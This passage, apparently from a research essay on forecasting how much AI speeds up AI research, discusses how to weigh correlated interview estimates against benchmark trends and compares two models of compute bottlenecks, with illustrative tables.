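| 15, independent | 44% | 2.1× | 77% | 2.3× |
| 15, correlation 0.2 | 17% | 2.0× | 46% | 2.2× |
| 15, correlation 0.5 | 9% | 1.9× | 29% | 2.1× |

Interviews outweigh the trend only if the trend is very uncertain and the interviewees' errors are independent. Colleagues who use the same models and read the same internal messages are unlikely to make independent errors. Even if the interviews do outweigh the trend, the estimate stays well inside METR's original interval.

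Interviewees may also take their numbers partly from the company's test scores, in which case their errors are correlated with the error in the trend. In the first example, a correlation above about 0.23 gives the interview a negative weight. At 0.5, the pooled estimate falls to 1.86, below both original estimates. This follows from the assumptions, although it looks absurd. If a noisy source shares the error of a precise one and comes out higher, the shared error probably pushed both up. In practice, nobody knows the correlation well enough to use a negative weight, and it would be more sensible to leave the interview out.

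None of this corrects for a bias that all the interviewees share. The developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated their speed by about 50%. If the interviewees' figure of 2.5 were too high by the same proportion, the corrected figure would be 1.7, and the interviews would lower the estimate instead of raising it. A forecaster who can't tell whether the interviews should raise or lower a measurement has little reason to adjust it much because of them.

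### Where an interview can change the forecast

Past scores may contain almost no information about future bottlenecks. Two models of research can give the same results for everything observed so far and still predict different take-offs.

In Greenblatt's formula, research speed on a fixed supply of chips rises with labour^0.55. This assumes that faster workers can always make up for some of the shortage of chips, for example by designing better experiments. An alternative is to assume that some of the waiting can't be shortened, similar to the strict bottleneck that Kwa considers for code. Suppose training runs that nobody can shorten took up 29% of a project's time before AI, and AI speeds up only the rest. The 29% is an assumption, chosen so that the two models agree when each worker is 4 times as fast.

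| Individual speed-up | Research speed if labour can replace chips | Research speed with a fixed wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.5× | 1.6× |
| 4× | 2.1× | 2.1× |
| 10× | 3.5× | 2.8× |
| 30× | 6.5× | 3.2× |
| Unlimited | No limit | 3.4× |

No realistic measurement could distinguish these models up to a speed-up of 4. At a speed-up of 30, one gives twice the speed of the other, and the slower one can never go much further. Fitting the early data more carefully would not show which model is closer to the truth, but someone who runs the experiments might know.

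Suppose a forecaster gives each model a 50% chance, then interviews an engineer who describes several recent cases in which a team replaced one long training run with many short ones and got the same answer. If the forecaster thinks such a report is three times as likely when labour can replace chips, the chance of that model rises to 75%, and so does the chance that research can ever go more than 3.4 times as fast. These probabilities are invented, but they show that an interview can change the forecast substantially, even though this kind of source could not change the measured speed of 1.9. A second report about the same experiments, from a colleague on the same team, should add very little.

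The interviews published so far don't settle the choice between the two models. Forethought's participants disagreed widely about how much smaller experiments could help, and METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times. A forecaster who had switched models each time would have alternated between 3.2 and 6.5. Keeping both models and changing only their probabilities avoids this.

It also helps to ask engineers about things that have already happened, because their answers are easier to check than guesses about research in 2028. For example, a company has records of how long its full-size runs took last year and how many of the methods it adopted had first succeeded on small models.
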